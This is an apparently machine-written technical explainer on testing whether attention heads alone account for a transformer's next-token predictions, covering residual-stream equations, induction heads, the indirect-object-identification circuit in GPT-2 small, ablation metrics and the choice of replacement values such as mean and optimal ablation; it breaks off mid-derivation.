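# Ablating MLP layers to test whether attention heads alone account for a transformer's next-token predictions

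## What attention heads and MLP layers do in a transformer

A transformer language model takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. It consists of a stack of blocks, each with an attention layer and an MLP layer. The attention layer moves information between token positions. The MLP layer (multilayer perceptron, also called a feed-forward network or FFN) transforms the vector at each position separately. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to work out which algorithms a trained network runs, had early success with attention layers and much less with MLP layers, so some of their best-known explanations mention only attention heads. To test whether such an explanation is complete, researchers can switch off the MLP layers and check whether the model still makes the same prediction. How much this test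 can show depends on what each kind of layer does in the intact model.

### One token's path through a block

The model starts with an embedding, a vector for the token at position $i$. GPT-2 and similar models add a second vector that encodes the position. The sum is the first state of the residual stream, the vector that the model updates at each position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gives its length as hundreds of entries in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. Every attention head and every MLP layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output back in. The stream itself does no processing, and whatever a layer adds stays there unless a later layer cancels it.

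Number the blocks from zero and write $x_i^l$ for the stream at position $i$ as it enters block $l$. Apart from the numbering, the equations below follow Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*. One block performs two additions:

$$x_i^{\text{mid},l} = x_i^l + \sum_h \text{Attn}^{l,h}(x_1^l, \dots, x_i^l)$$

$$x_i^{l+1} = x_i^{\text{mid},l} + \text{MLP}^l(x_i^{\text{mid},l})$$

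The sum in the first line runs over the heads of the attention layer, which work in parallel. GPT-2 small, the model used in much of the research on this subject, has 12 blocks with 12 heads each. Researchers name a head by its layer and index, so head 9.6 is head 6 of layer 9.

Before a layer reads from the stream, the model normalizes the vector. In GPT-2 the operation is LayerNorm:

$$\text{LN}(z) = \frac{z - \mu(z)}{\sigma(z)} \odot \gamma + \beta$$

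Here $\mu(z)$ and $\sigma(z)$ are the mean and standard deviation of the entries of $z$, $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication, and $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned vectors. LayerNorm centres the vector and rescales it to length $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of entries, before applying $\gamma$ and $\beta$. Newer models often use RMSNorm, which leaves out the centring. The division by $\sigma(z)$ is the only nonlinear step, and it matters for ablation because $\sigma(z)$ depends on everything in the stream. If one component adds a large vector, the next layer receives a smaller contribution from every other component.

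Now write $\hat{x}_i$ for the normalized stream and drop the layer index. An attention head has four learned matrices, and it uses them in two steps:

$$a_{ij} = \text{softmax}_{j \le i}\left(\frac{(\hat{x}_i W_Q)(\hat{x}_j W_K)^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)$$

$$\text{Attn}_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, \hat{x}_j W_V W_O$$

In the first step, the head computes a query vector at position $i$ and a key vector at each position $j$ up to $i$, all of length $d_k$, and takes the dot product of the query with each key. The softmax turns these scores into positive weights that sum to one. The weight $a_{ij}$ is the share of position $i$'s attention that goes to position $j$, and the table of weights is the head's attention pattern. In the second step, the head multiplies the stream at each source position by the value matrix $W_V$ and the output matrix $W_O$, averages the results using the attention weights,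 and adds the average to the stream at position $i$. If a head puts 0.9 of its attention on "Mary" and 0.1 on the first token of the sentence, it adds 0.9 times the transformed "Mary" vector plus 0.1 times the transformed first-token vector.

The query and key matrices determine which positions a head attends to, and the value and output matrices determine what it adds to the residual stream from those positions. Elhage and colleagues call the first pair the QK circuit and the second the OV circuit.

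The MLP layer is simpler to write down. Leaving out the constant bias terms,

$$\text{MLP}(x_i) = g(\hat{x}_i W_{\text{in}})\, W_{\text{out}}$$

where $g$ is a fixed nonlinear function that acts on each entry. In the original transformer, which *Attention Is All You Need* (2017) introduced, $g$ is ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero; the stream there has 512 entries and the inner layer 2,048. GPT-2 uses GELU, a smoothed relative of ReLU. Each entry of the inner layer is a neuron. A neuron responds to some direction in the stream, and the strength of its response sets how much of its own output vector the layer adds.

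After the last block the model normalizes the stream at the final position once more and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix $W_U$. This gives one score per token in the vocabulary, the token's logit, and a softmax over the logits gives the probabilities. Since the stream is a sum, the logits are a sum too, up to that last normalization:

$$\text{logits} = \Big(x_n^0 + \sum_{l,h} \text{Attn}_n^{l,h} + \sum_l \text{MLP}_n^l\Big) W_U$$

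We cannot divide credit for a prediction between the heads and the MLPs from this equation alone, because later layers use the outputs of earlier ones. A head in layer 5, for example, computes its attention weights and values from a stream that already contains the outputs of MLP layers 0 to 4. Some of the head's output may be information that those MLPs computed and the head only passed along, and we cannot separate the two by inspecting the sum. This is the main reason for intervening on the model.

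### Why the two layers are not interchangeable

A transformer applies its MLP layers "to each position separately and identically" (*Attention Is All You Need*), and it applies normalization and the unembedding the same way. So a name at position 4 can affect the prediction at position 14 only if attention heads carry information there, either directly or through positions in between. Without attention layers, the model can use only the current token and its position. Elhage and colleagues analyze a model with no layers at all, which can at best approximate bigram statistics, the frequencies with which one token follows another. Adding any number of MLP layers to that model would still not let it use earlier tokens.

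It is harder to see what attention lacks, because attention is not a linear operation. In a thought experiment, Elhage and colleagues run a model that has no MLP layers (setting normalization aside), record every head's attention pattern, then run the model again with those patterns fixed. In the second run, the logits are a linear function of the input tokens, so all the nonlinearity in the first run came from choosing where to attend. Fixing the attention patterns does not make a model with MLP layers linear, because GELU is nonlinear in the content of the residual stream.

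In *A Controlled Study of Attention-Only Transformers*, Ndubuaku, Mosoyan and colleagues (2026) give short proofs about what attention layers compute in the attention-only models they trained. For a fixed attention pattern, an attention layer is a linear map of its normalized input. Before the output matrix is applied, a head's update is a weighted average of value vectors from the context, so the head selects and blends information already in the context. If the sequence is a single token, a head can attend only to that token. A network of $L$ attention layers then reduces to a product of matrices in which only $L$ numbers, one normalization factor per layer, depend on the input, so the network has very little capacity to process a token on its own.

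*Is More Data Worth the Cost?* (2026) correctly points out that self-attention is itself highly nonlinear because its weights depend on the data, although textbooks often call MLPs the primary source of nonlinearity in a transformer. The claim about MLPs should therefore be limited to nonlinearity at each position. Without MLP layers, a model still selects nonlinearly which positions to draw information from, but it has no learned nonlinear function to apply to that information once it reaches a position.

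Elhage and colleagues give an example of how a single head in a one-layer attention-only model can promote wrong predictions along with correct ones. A head that attends back to "keep" may make "mind" more likely after "keep … in" and "bay" more likely after "keep … at". The head stores these patterns as two separate factors, one linking "keep" to the current word and the other linking "keep" to the predicted word. It must therefore also make "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely. An MLP layer after the head could in principle fix this, because a neuron can respond to the combination of "keep" appearing earlier and "in" being the current word.

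MLP layers also hold most of the parameters. In a standard block, the heads' query, key, value and output matrices add up to four $d \times d$ matrices, or $4d^2$ parameters. The MLP layer usually has $4d$ neurons, so its two matrices hold $8d^2$, which is two thirds of the parameters outside the embeddings. This figure applies to dense models, which use every parameter for every token. Many recent models instead split each MLP layer into "experts" and use only a few of them per token. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) lists 116.83 billion parameters for the larger model, of which 114.71 billion are in MLP layers and 0.96 billion in attention. But for any given token, that model uses only 4 of the 128 experts in each layer, and about 5.1 billion parameters in total. The MLP layers' share of parameters is therefore a poor guide to how much they contribute to a particular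 prediction.

### Circuits and ablation

Interpretability researchers usually state their explanations as circuits. They treat the model's computation as a graph whose nodes are components, such as heads and MLP layers, and whose edges are the routes by which one component's output reaches another. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) defines a circuit as a subgraph responsible for some behaviour. Elhage and colleagues report that ordinary transformers contain some circuits that look "primarily attentional", in which the heads interact with each other and with the embeddings, and the MLP layers seem to play no part.

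The standard check on a proposed circuit is ablation, also called a knockout. The experimenter lets the model run but replaces a component's output with something that carries no information about the current input. For an MLP layer, the second addition in the block becomes

$$x_i^{l+1} = x_i^{\text{mid},l} + c_i^l$$

where $c_i^l$ may be zeros, an average over other inputs, or the layer's output on a different input. The rest of the network runs as before, on a stream that now lacks whatever the layer would have supplied. If the prediction suffers, the layer was doing something for it, though possibly something quite general. To test a whole circuit, one ablates everything outside it and looks at the logits that remain.

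### Copying a repeated sequence

Two tasks recur throughout the work on attention circuits. The simpler one is to continue a repeated sequence by predicting [B] after [A][B] … [A]. Given "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", a model that does this will predict "sat".

The heads responsible are induction heads, whose mechanism is known in detail in small models. It requires two heads in different layers. In the earlier layer, a previous-token head at "sat" attends one step back and adds the identity of "cat" to the residual stream at "sat". In the later layer, the induction head at the second "cat" forms a query for "cat". Its keys include the information the earlier head added, so the query best matches the key at "sat", and the attention weight goes to that position. The head's value and output matrices then copy "sat" to the current position, which raises the logit for "sat". If the current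 token has not occurred before, the head attends to the first token of the sequence and adds almost nothing. Because the later head depends on the earlier one, models with a single attention layer do not develop induction heads.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines an induction head by its behaviour on a random sequence of tokens followed by a repeat of the same sequence. If [B] follows [A] in the first sequence, the head has to attend from the second [A] to the first [B] and make [B] more likely as the next token. The rule works whatever [A] and [B] are, and because the tokens are random, the head can't use ordinary word statistics. Wang and colleagues ran this test on GPT-2 small with 100 random tokens and their repeat. Heads 5.5 and 6.9 were both among the five that attended most strongly to the right position and among the twenty that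 contributed most to predicting the next token.

Olsson and colleagues defined induction heads by their behaviour because working out the mechanism from the weights is much harder once a model has MLP layers. GPT-2 small has MLP layers, and its induction heads are identified by what they do. This leaves open whether they could do it without the MLP layers.

### Indirect object identification

The other task comes from Wang and colleagues, who call it indirect object identification (IOI). The model sees a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". The subject, John, appears twice, and the indirect object, Mary, appears once. Wang and colleagues generated these sentences from 15 templates, using single-token first names.

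The main metric was the logit difference, which is the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the other name. Over 100,000 examples, GPT-2 small had a mean logit difference of 3.56 and gave the correct name the higher logit 99.3% of the time. A difference of 3.56 means that the model gives the correct name about 35 times the probability of the other. The correct name's average probability was 49%, and most of the rest went to words other than the two names, which the logit difference ignores.

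The circuit that Wang and colleagues propose contains 26 attention heads in seven classes and no MLP layers. At the second "John", duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John" and mark the name as a repeat. Induction heads supply the same signal by another route. S-inhibition heads (S for subject) carry the signal to the end of the sentence, where it changes the queries of the name-mover heads so that they attend to "Mary" instead of "John". The name movers then copy "Mary" to the output. The MLP layers kept running in the experiments that identified which heads matter, so those experiments don't establish that attention heads alone are enough.

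In both tasks, the answer already appears in the prompt, and attention heads can carry a token from one position to another. The model might therefore make the same prediction without its MLP layers.

*Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (Adhikari, 2025) gives the guess some support. Adhikari reduced IOI to a fixed template over six names and two marker tokens and trained tiny models with neither MLP layers nor normalization. A model with a single head failed, giving each of the two names a probability of about one half, but a model with one layer and two heads reached perfect accuracy. Roughly, one head wrote the sum of the two names' vectors and the other wrote the correct name minus the wrong one, so that the wrong name cancelled. The task has only 60 possible sequences, though, and every training batch contained all of them,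 so the perfect score doesn't show whether the model could handle new names or new sentences. GPT-2 small, by contrast, learned the task with twelve MLP layers, and Wang and colleagues found that it could no longer do IOI once they had knocked out every MLP layer after the first.

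## Stating the claim that attention heads are enough, and measuring it

Wang and colleagues list no MLP layers in their IOI circuit, yet GPT-2 small fails at the task without most of them. These two results do not contradict each other. "Attention alone accounts for the prediction" can mean at least four things, and each needs its own experiment:

1. The direct-write claim: heads write the answer into the residual stream in a form that the unembedding can read. To test it, multiply a head's output by the unembedding vectors of the candidate tokens, or change the output only on its direct path to the logits (path patching).
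2. The MLPs-running claim: a chosen set of heads is enough as long as every MLP layer keeps working. To test it, ablate all the other heads and let the MLP layers recompute their outputs.
3. The MLPs-constant claim: heads are enough even when the MLP outputs carry nothing about the part of the input that decides the answer. To test it, replace each MLP output with its average over similar prompts (mean ablation) or with its value on a prompt with different names.
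4. The MLPs-removed claim: heads are enough with no MLP output at all. To test it, replace every MLP output with zeros.

The last two are easy to confuse. In IOI, an MLP layer might add the same vector to every prompt, meaning roughly "a name comes next". Averaging leaves that vector in place and zeroing deletes it. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, recommend zero ablation to researchers who want their circuit to include the mechanism that makes the model output a name, and mean ablation to those who take that behavior as given. They also examined a tiny transformer, compiled from a program so that its algorithm is known, in which one head uses only the positional information in its input. Swapping in the input from another prompt changes nothing, because positions are the same in every prompt, but zeroing the input destroys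 the information. Whether the connection carrying that input belongs to the circuit therefore depends on whether the circuit is defined by swapping or by zeroing.

In one protein model, attention layers carry a prediction but cannot make it alone. *Retrieval and competition* (2026) studies how the model predicts methionine, the amino acid that usually starts a protein, at a masked position. The full model predicted methionine every time, but it never did so with only the attention in layers 1 and 6 running. The success rate rose to 80.4% when three MLP layers ran at the start-of-sequence marker and those two attention layers ran at the masked position. That last run also restricted the working components to particular positions, so the difference between the two partial runs does not cleanly measure what the MLP layers add.

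### What the IOI experiments tested

In their main experiments, Wang and colleagues "do not intervene on MLPs, layer norms, or embedding matrices". To test the whole circuit, they replaced the outputs of heads outside it with averages and let all twelve MLP layers run on the altered residual stream. The mean logit difference fell by 0.46 from 3.56, so the circuit kept 87% of it. This supports the claim that attention heads are enough when the MLPs are left running.

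Their evidence that certain heads write directly to the logits also doesn't rule out a contribution from MLP layers. When they replaced the output of heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 on the way to the logits, the logit difference dropped sharply. But their definition of a direct path excludes only routes through other attention heads, so part of the effect may pass through later MLP layers. They also tested whether these heads copy names in general. They multiplied the residual stream at a name's position by the head's value and output matrices and then by the unembedding, and checked whether the name was among the top five tokens. It was in over 95% of cases, compared with less than 20% for an average head. However, they took the residual stream after MLP0, so the heads copied names that an MLP layer had already processed.

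Miller and colleagues compare the methods of seven patching studies and list attention heads as the only components tested in the IOI study. They list the same for a study of how a model completes Python docstrings, but that model has no MLP layers, so its test leaves nothing out. The restriction matters for IOI because that model does have MLP layers. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, call the IOI circuit "attention-only", which accurately describes the listed components but is easy to read as a claim that the heads are enough with the MLPs removed.

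In an appendix, Wang and colleagues report an experiment that bears on the stronger claims. Knocking out every MLP layer after the first took the logit difference from 3.56 to −1.1, so on average the model preferred the wrong name. Knocking out MLP0 alone also made the difference negative. Because the knockouts replaced outputs with their averages, these results are evidence against the MLPs-constant claim for GPT-2 small. They don't show whether the heads lacked information about the names or received inputs too unlike the usual ones.

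Circuit searches that allow MLP layers as components tend to include them in the circuits they find. Li and Subramani ran automatic searches on six tasks, including IOI, in the newer Llama-3.2-3B. The six circuits shared 17 components, 14 of which were MLP layers.

### Late attention layers "alone"

The title of *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2026) seems to settle whether attention alone is enough for copying. The researchers tested Qwen3-8B-Base, which has 36 blocks, by putting 100 names into five prompt templates. One template states "Einstein is my friend" and then asks for the friend's name.

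In their first method, only a window of consecutive layers can access the name. They run the prompt up to the start of the window and save the hidden state at the name's position. They insert that state into a second run, where the final position can attend to it only inside the window, and save the final position's state at the window's end. Then they insert this state into a third run, on a prompt with an unrelated token instead of the name, and let the model finish. If the model outputs the name, the layers in the window must have retrieved it. Windows of 8, 10 or 12 layers in the first half of the model never succeeded. Windows in the second half did, mainly because of one group of layers around layer 20 and another near the end.

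No step switches off an MLP layer. The saved state has already passed through every MLP layer before the window, and the MLP layers inside and after the window run as usual. The second method sets chosen attention weights to zero after the softmax and also leaves the MLP layers running. "Alone" therefore means the layers in the window can work without other layers' attention to the name. This is a version of the MLPs-running claim, and the paper has no evidence on the two stronger claims.

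The success rates also come from selected prompts. The window method requires that the other words in the prompt not attend to the name, and He and colleagues first dropped examples where this restriction alone produced a wrong name or garbled output.

### What heads can compute when MLP outputs are constant

Ndubuaku and colleagues proved two properties of attention-only models: linearity under a fixed attention pattern and the averaging of value vectors. Both still hold if every MLP layer adds a fixed vector, because a fixed vector affects neither proof.

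For linearity, take two sets of normalized inputs, $\hat{x}_j$ and $\hat{y}_j$, and two numbers $\alpha$ and $\beta$. For one head at position $i$,

$$\sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}(\alpha \hat{x}_j + \beta \hat{y}_j) W_V W_O = \alpha \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\hat{x}_j W_V W_O + \beta \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\hat{y}_j W_V W_O$$

since the weights $a_{ij}$ and the matrices do not change. Adding up the heads preserves the property. (Where a model has bias terms, as GPT-2 does, the update is linear plus a constant.)

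Before the output matrix, an attention head's output is a weighted average of value vectors. Let $v_j = \hat{x}_j W_V$ be the value vector at position $j$. The head's output at position $i$ is then $\sum_{j \le i} a_{ij} v_j$, where the weights $a_{ij}$ are positive and sum to one. If two positions have the value vectors $(2, 0)$ and $(0, 4)$, a head that attends to them with weights 0.75 and 0.25 outputs $(1.5, 1)$. No choice of weights gives $(2, 4)$, the sum of the two vectors.

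Now fix the normalization factors too. Every block is then a linear map plus a constant, and so is the whole chain, much as in Elhage and colleagues' thought experiment:

$$\text{logits} = b + \sum_{j} x_j^0\, T_j$$

The matrix $T_j$ depends on the weights, the attention patterns and the normalization factors, while $b$ contains the constants, including those from the MLP layers. Each token adds its own term to the logits, and the size of that term does not depend on what the other tokens are.

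*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes a hypothetical circuit that shows what is lost when the MLPs are ablated. A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination by raising the logit of "Prize". That one head is enough while the neuron runs, so the claim that attention heads are enough with the MLPs running is true here. If the neuron's output is held constant and the attention patterns are fixed, "Nobel" and "Peace" can each add to the logit of "Prize", but together they add no more than the sum of their separate effects, and "Nobel" adds just as much before any other word.

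In an ordinary ablated run, however, the heads recompute their patterns, and attention scores are products of two stream vectors. Heads can therefore still compare tokens, such as by detecting that "John" has occurred before. The argument above doesn't rule out copying or IOI. It only shows that all interaction between tokens has to come from the attention weights and the normalization. For the same reason, reusing patterns from an intact run tests a weaker claim. MLP layers helped produce those patterns, so a pass would show that heads can carry the answer once the patterns are supplied.

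### Choosing prompts and a metric

To confirm a circuit, Heimersheim and Nanda advise testing it on a wide range of prompts that vary everything it is supposed to handle. The result holds only for that range. Small changes to a prompt can matter even in an intact model. When Wang and colleagues added a sentence that mentioned Mary a second time, GPT-2 small's logit difference fell from 3.55 to 1.23, and the model ranked the wrong name higher in 23.4% of cases instead of 0.7%.

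Four metrics are common. Let $p$ be the intact model's probabilities and $q$ the ablated model's, and let $c$ be the correct token and $w$ a chosen wrong one.

- The logit difference between $c$ and $w$ equals $\ln(q_c/q_w)$.
- Accuracy is the share of prompts on which the model ranks $c$ first, either among all tokens or only against $w$.
- The cross-entropy on the true token is $-\ln q_c$. Subtracting the intact model's value gives the ablation loss gap.
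- The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the intact model is $\sum_t p_t \ln(p_t/q_t)$, summed over the whole vocabulary.

They can disagree completely. In the invented example below, an ablation makes both names a hundred times less likely.

| | Intact model | Ablated model |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "Mary" | 0.60 | 0.006 |
| Probability of "John" | 0.03 | 0.0003 |
| Probability of "the" | 0.20 | 0.90 |
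| Probability of everything else | 0.17 | 0.0937 |
| Logit difference, "Mary" minus "John" | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Is "Mary" ahead of "John"? | yes | yes |
| Top prediction | "Mary" | "the" |
| Cross-entropy on "Mary" | 0.51 | 5.12 |
| KL divergence from the intact model | 0 | 2.70 |

(The divergence treats "everything else" as one token.) The ablation left the logit difference unchanged but greatly increased the cross-entropy. A result like this could well occur when MLP layers supply the information that a name comes next. It supports the claim that heads choose between Mary and John, but contradicts the claim that heads account for the next-token prediction.

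Heimersheim and Nanda recommend computing several metrics and, where they disagree, trust the logit difference most. Components add to logits, so equal contributions change the logits equally, but the same contribution can change a probability by 1 point or by 40 depending on the starting level. In an extreme example, *Forbidden Facts* (2023) notes that raising a token's probability from 99% to 99.9999% requires its logit to rise by 9.22. This is a good reason to prefer the logit difference when dividing credit among components, but a test of whether heads are enough for the whole prediction also needs cross-entropy or KL divergence.

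The logit difference can also improve when a patch damages the model. Some experiments start from a prompt that makes the model favour the wrong answer and try to restore the right one. Suppose the logit difference is −3 on that prompt and 3 on the original. A patch that breaks the model and leaves all tokens equally likely gives a difference of 0, which looks like half a recovery. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise checking the two answers separately.

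Accuracy has the opposite weakness, since it ignores any change that does not cross a threshold. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (2023) prefers the fractional drop in logit difference to the share of flipped predictions, partly for this reason. The choice of metric can also change which MLP outputs seem to matter. In GPT-2 XL, *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that the MLP outputs at the last token of a sentence's subject stood out more when measured by probability than by logit difference, with ratios of 4.33 and 1.22 under one way of corrupting the prompt.

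The test also needs a definition of a correct answer. He and colleagues looked for the name anywhere in a completion of up to 12 tokens and kept two scores, a strict one for the exact name and a lenient one that also counted answers like "albert" for "Einstein". When they stopped the other words in the prompt from attending to the name, almost half the answers were correct only on the lenient score, such as "George" for "Orwell". In those cases the model has not copied the token.

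Cross-entropy measures how well the ablated model predicts the actual next token, while KL divergence measures how closely its predictions match the intact model's, including the mistakes. KL divergence is therefore better suited to a claim about how a model arrives at its predictions, although it also counts differences among words that are irrelevant to the study.

The result also depends on the order of averaging. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences first and then took the percentage. Miller and colleagues took the percentage for each prompt first and got substantially higher figures. Suppose the intact model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. The first method gives $4/4.5$, or 89%, and the second gives the average of 75% and 200%, or 138%. In the real data, some prompts came out at tens of thousands of percent. The circuit matched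 the model on average but differed from it on many individual sentences, which is a reason to report the spread along with the mean.

### Necessity, sufficiency and a pass mark

A component is necessary for a behaviour if disabling it breaks the behaviour, and a set of components is sufficient if it produces the behaviour with everything else disabled. Under both the MLPs-constant and MLPs-removed claims, the heads are sufficient, or equivalently, the MLP layers taken together are not necessary.

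It matters whether the MLP layers are tested together or one at a time. Wang and colleagues found that the model still did well at IOI after they knocked out any one MLP layer other than the first, but failed when they knocked out all eleven of those layers at once. If either of two components can do a job, removing only one has no effect, so a researcher who tests them one at a time will conclude that neither matters. Several small contributions that add up would produce the same pattern.

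Sufficiency has a second meaning in restoring experiments, where a component is sufficient if inserting its saved output brings the behaviour back. In the "Nobel Peace" circuit, inserting the neuron's saved output into a run on random words restores "Prize". But the neuron computed that output from what the head had copied, so the result does not show that the neuron can do the task without the head. A late attention layer that passes such a test may likewise be passing on results that earlier MLP layers computed.

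A sufficient circuit may still work differently from the intact model. Wang and colleagues added a completeness test, which removes the same heads from the circuit and the full model and compares the results. For some sets of heads, the results differed by as much as 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference, so the full model was using something that the circuit left out.

Calling 87% a pass is a choice, and so is much of the method behind the number. Miller and colleagues retested the same IOI circuit with other reasonable settings and got scores from below 0% to above 100%. Anyone who picks the settings or the pass mark after seeing the results can therefore reach either verdict. It is better to record predictions before measuring, as Ndubuaku and colleagues did in their work on models trained without MLP layers. One of their predictions turned out false. A later one, that the loss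 gap on web text would be between 0.02 and 0.05 nats (the unit of loss with natural logarithms), was correct, with a measured gap of 0.040.

The experiment needs a control because removing a large part of a network hurts its performance on almost any task. Li and Subramani compared each circuit with a random set of components of the same number and type, and also with the circuits for other tasks. With one search method, ablating a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit. With the other method, the difference was 5.4 points. An experiment that ablates every MLP layer can't use a random set of MLP layers as a control because none are left to choose from, so the control has to be a second task run on the same ablated model. If the model fails at IOI and also can't continue a repeated random sequence, its failure at IOI is little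 evidence of a problem specific to names.

To test whether GPT-2 small's attention heads are enough when the MLP outputs are held constant, an experimenter might run IOI sentences from all 15 templates in both name orders. They would replace all 12 MLP outputs with averages over sentences with three unrelated names, and recompute the attention patterns. The heads would pass if the mean logit difference stayed above 80% of its value in the intact model and the cross-entropy on the right name rose by less than 0.5 nats. Repeated random sequences would serve as the control task. Both thresholds are arbitrary, so the experimenter should fix them before the first run.

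## Choosing what replaces the MLP output

The experiment just outlined replaces every MLP output with an average over sentences that contain three unrelated names. Zeros, the layer's output on some other prompt, or a trained constant would also remove the layer's information about the current names, but results can vary greatly with the replacement. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, ablated the components of GPT-2 small one at a time on IOI. The average damage was about 17 times as large with zeros as with the best constant, found by training. So when a model fails a test of whether its attention heads are enough, the choice of replacement may be the cause.

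### Six replacements

Let $m_i^l(x)$ be the output of MLP layer $l$ at position $i$ when the intact model runs on prompt $x$. In the ablated run, the experimenter adds a different vector $c_i^l$ to the residual stream in its place. Let $x'$ be another prompt, drawn at random, independently of $x$. Let $\pi(x)$ be a partner for $x$ that keeps most of its words but lacks the information that decides the answer. For the IOI sentence about Mary and John, the partner could be "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Carol gave a drink to", which has no single right answer.

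| Replacement | Value of $c_i^l$ | What it still contains |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | $0$ | nothing |
| Mean | $\mathbb{E}_{x'}[m_i^l(x')]$ | whatever the reference prompts have in common |
| Counterfactual mean | $\mathbb{E}_{x'}[m_i^l(\pi(x'))]$ | whatever the partner prompts have in common |
| Resample | $m_i^l(x')$ | the details of a different prompt |
| Counterfactual | $m_i^l(\pi(x))$ | what $x$ shares with its partner, plus the partner's own details |
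| Optimal | $a^*$, defined below | whatever fixed vector best preserves the predictions |

Suppose that an MLP output at the end of an IOI sentence contains the fixed "a name comes next" vector, a part reflecting the drink and the store, and a part reflecting Mary and John. Replacing the output with zeros deletes all three, while replacing it with a mean over many different sentences keeps only the fixed vector. Resample ablation also keeps the fixed vector but adds details from an unrelated sentence. Counterfactual ablation keeps the first two parts and swaps Mary and John for other names.

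The optimal constant is the vector that gives the ablated model the lowest expected loss:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a g(a), \qquad g(a) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\, \mathcal{L}(M_a(x), M(x))$$

Here $D$ is the distribution of test prompts, $M(x)$ is the intact model's prediction, and $M_a(x)$ is its prediction when the component outputs $a$. Li and Janson use the KL divergence from the intact model as the loss $\mathcal{L}$. The intact model's divergence from itself is zero, so $g(a)$ equals the ablation loss gap. No formula gives $a^*$, so they start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent. In practice, the "optimal" constant is therefore the best one gradient descent finds.

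An ablation method is *total* if the replacement is statistically independent of the current prompt. Every method in the table meets this condition except counterfactual ablation, which is partial because the experimenter builds $\pi(x)$ from $x$. If the heads pass a test with counterfactual values, they can handle the names without help from the MLP layers. But the MLP outputs still varied with the rest of the sentence, so the heads may have used them for something else.

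Resampling all twelve MLP layers at once requires choosing whether to take every replacement output from the same other prompt or each layer's output from a different one. Outputs from the same prompt are consistent with each other and conflict only with the embeddings and the attention heads, whereas outputs from different prompts also conflict with each other.

### Deletion and spoofing

A replacement can harm a prediction in two ways, which Li and Janson call deletion and spoofing. Deletion removes information that the later layers needed, and spoofing inserts misleading information. The replacement value may lead the model to process the prompt as if it were a different one, or it may conflict with the outputs of other components and produce a combination that never occurred in training.

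In their example, a classifier with two possible inputs and two labels relies entirely on one component to distinguish the inputs. The intact classifier always gives the right label a probability of 1. If the component's information is removed and the classifier responds sensibly, it gives each label a probability of 0.5, and the KL divergence is $\ln 2$, or 0.69. If the experimenter instead replaces the component's value with its value on the other input, the classifier gives the wrong label a probability of 1, and the divergence is infinite. Both interventions remove the same information, so any divergence above 0.69 is due to spoofing.

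When we test attention heads, only the effect of deletion matters, because we want to know whether the heads can do without the information that the MLP layers compute. If the heads fail because an MLP output from a sentence about Charlie conflicts with an embedding of John, we still don't know whether they needed the deleted information.

Two invented cases show how the familiar replacements can go wrong. In the first, the right answer's lead over its closest rival is

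$$\text{margin} = h + m - 4$$

where $h = 2$ comes from the heads and $m$ from an MLP layer. The value of $m$ is 3 on half the prompts and 5 on the other half, and the fixed $-4$ comes from somewhere else in the model. The intact margin is therefore 1 or 3, and the model is always right. Setting $m$ to zero gives a margin of $-2$, and the model is always wrong. Setting it to its mean, 4, gives a margin of 2, and the model is right again. Nothing that $m$ conveys about the prompt is needed for the right answer. The model only needs its average, which offsets the $-4$.

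When the output depends linearly on $m$, as it does here, the damage splits neatly. Measure the damage as the squared change in the margin. For any constant $c$, with $\mu$ as the mean of $m$,

$$\mathbb{E}(c - m)^2 = \text{Var}(m) + (c - \mu)^2$$

The first term is the error from losing the information, which is the same for every constant. The second term is the extra error from a badly chosen constant. The variance here is 1, so the expected squared error is 1 for the mean and $1 + 16 = 17$ for zero. Resampling gives 2, because the inserted value varies as much as the original and independently of it.

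In the second case, $m$ is $+3$ on half the prompts and $-3$ on the other half, and later layers read only its size:

$$\text{margin} = h + |m| - 4$$

With $h = 2$, the intact margin is always 1. The mean of $m$ is now 0, which the layer never produces in the intact model, and it gives a margin of $-2$. Mean ablation therefore does exactly as much harm as zero ablation, even though it removes no information that matters, since the size of $m$ is 3 on every prompt.

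| Replacement for $m$ | Margin in the first case | Margin in the second case |
|---|---|---|
| None (intact model) | 1 or 3 | 1 |
| Zero | −2 | −2 |
| Mean | 2 | −2 |
| Resample | 1 or 3 | 1 |
| Optimal (for squared error) | 2 | 1 |

Replacing an MLP layer's output with its mean can give later layers an input unlike any they have received before. For example, if the layer's outputs fall into two clusters, the mean lies between them. Li and Janson show that the mean is the best constant under squared error when the rest of the model is linear in the component's output and the coefficients are independent of that output. They note that models are usually far from linear in this sense, and that the mean can then be an arbitrarily bad choice.

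### Why no input-independent replacement beats the optimal constant

Unlike the mean, the optimal constant is guaranteed to give the smallest gap of any replacement that is independent of the prompt, including random ones.

Let $A$ be any replacement that is independent of $x$. It may be a fixed vector, such as zero or the mean, or a random one, such as the layer's output on another prompt. First average the loss over prompts with $A$ held at a particular value $a$. Because $A$ is independent of $x$, knowing that $A = a$ does not change the distribution of prompts, so this average is just $g(a)$. Then average over the possible values of $A$:

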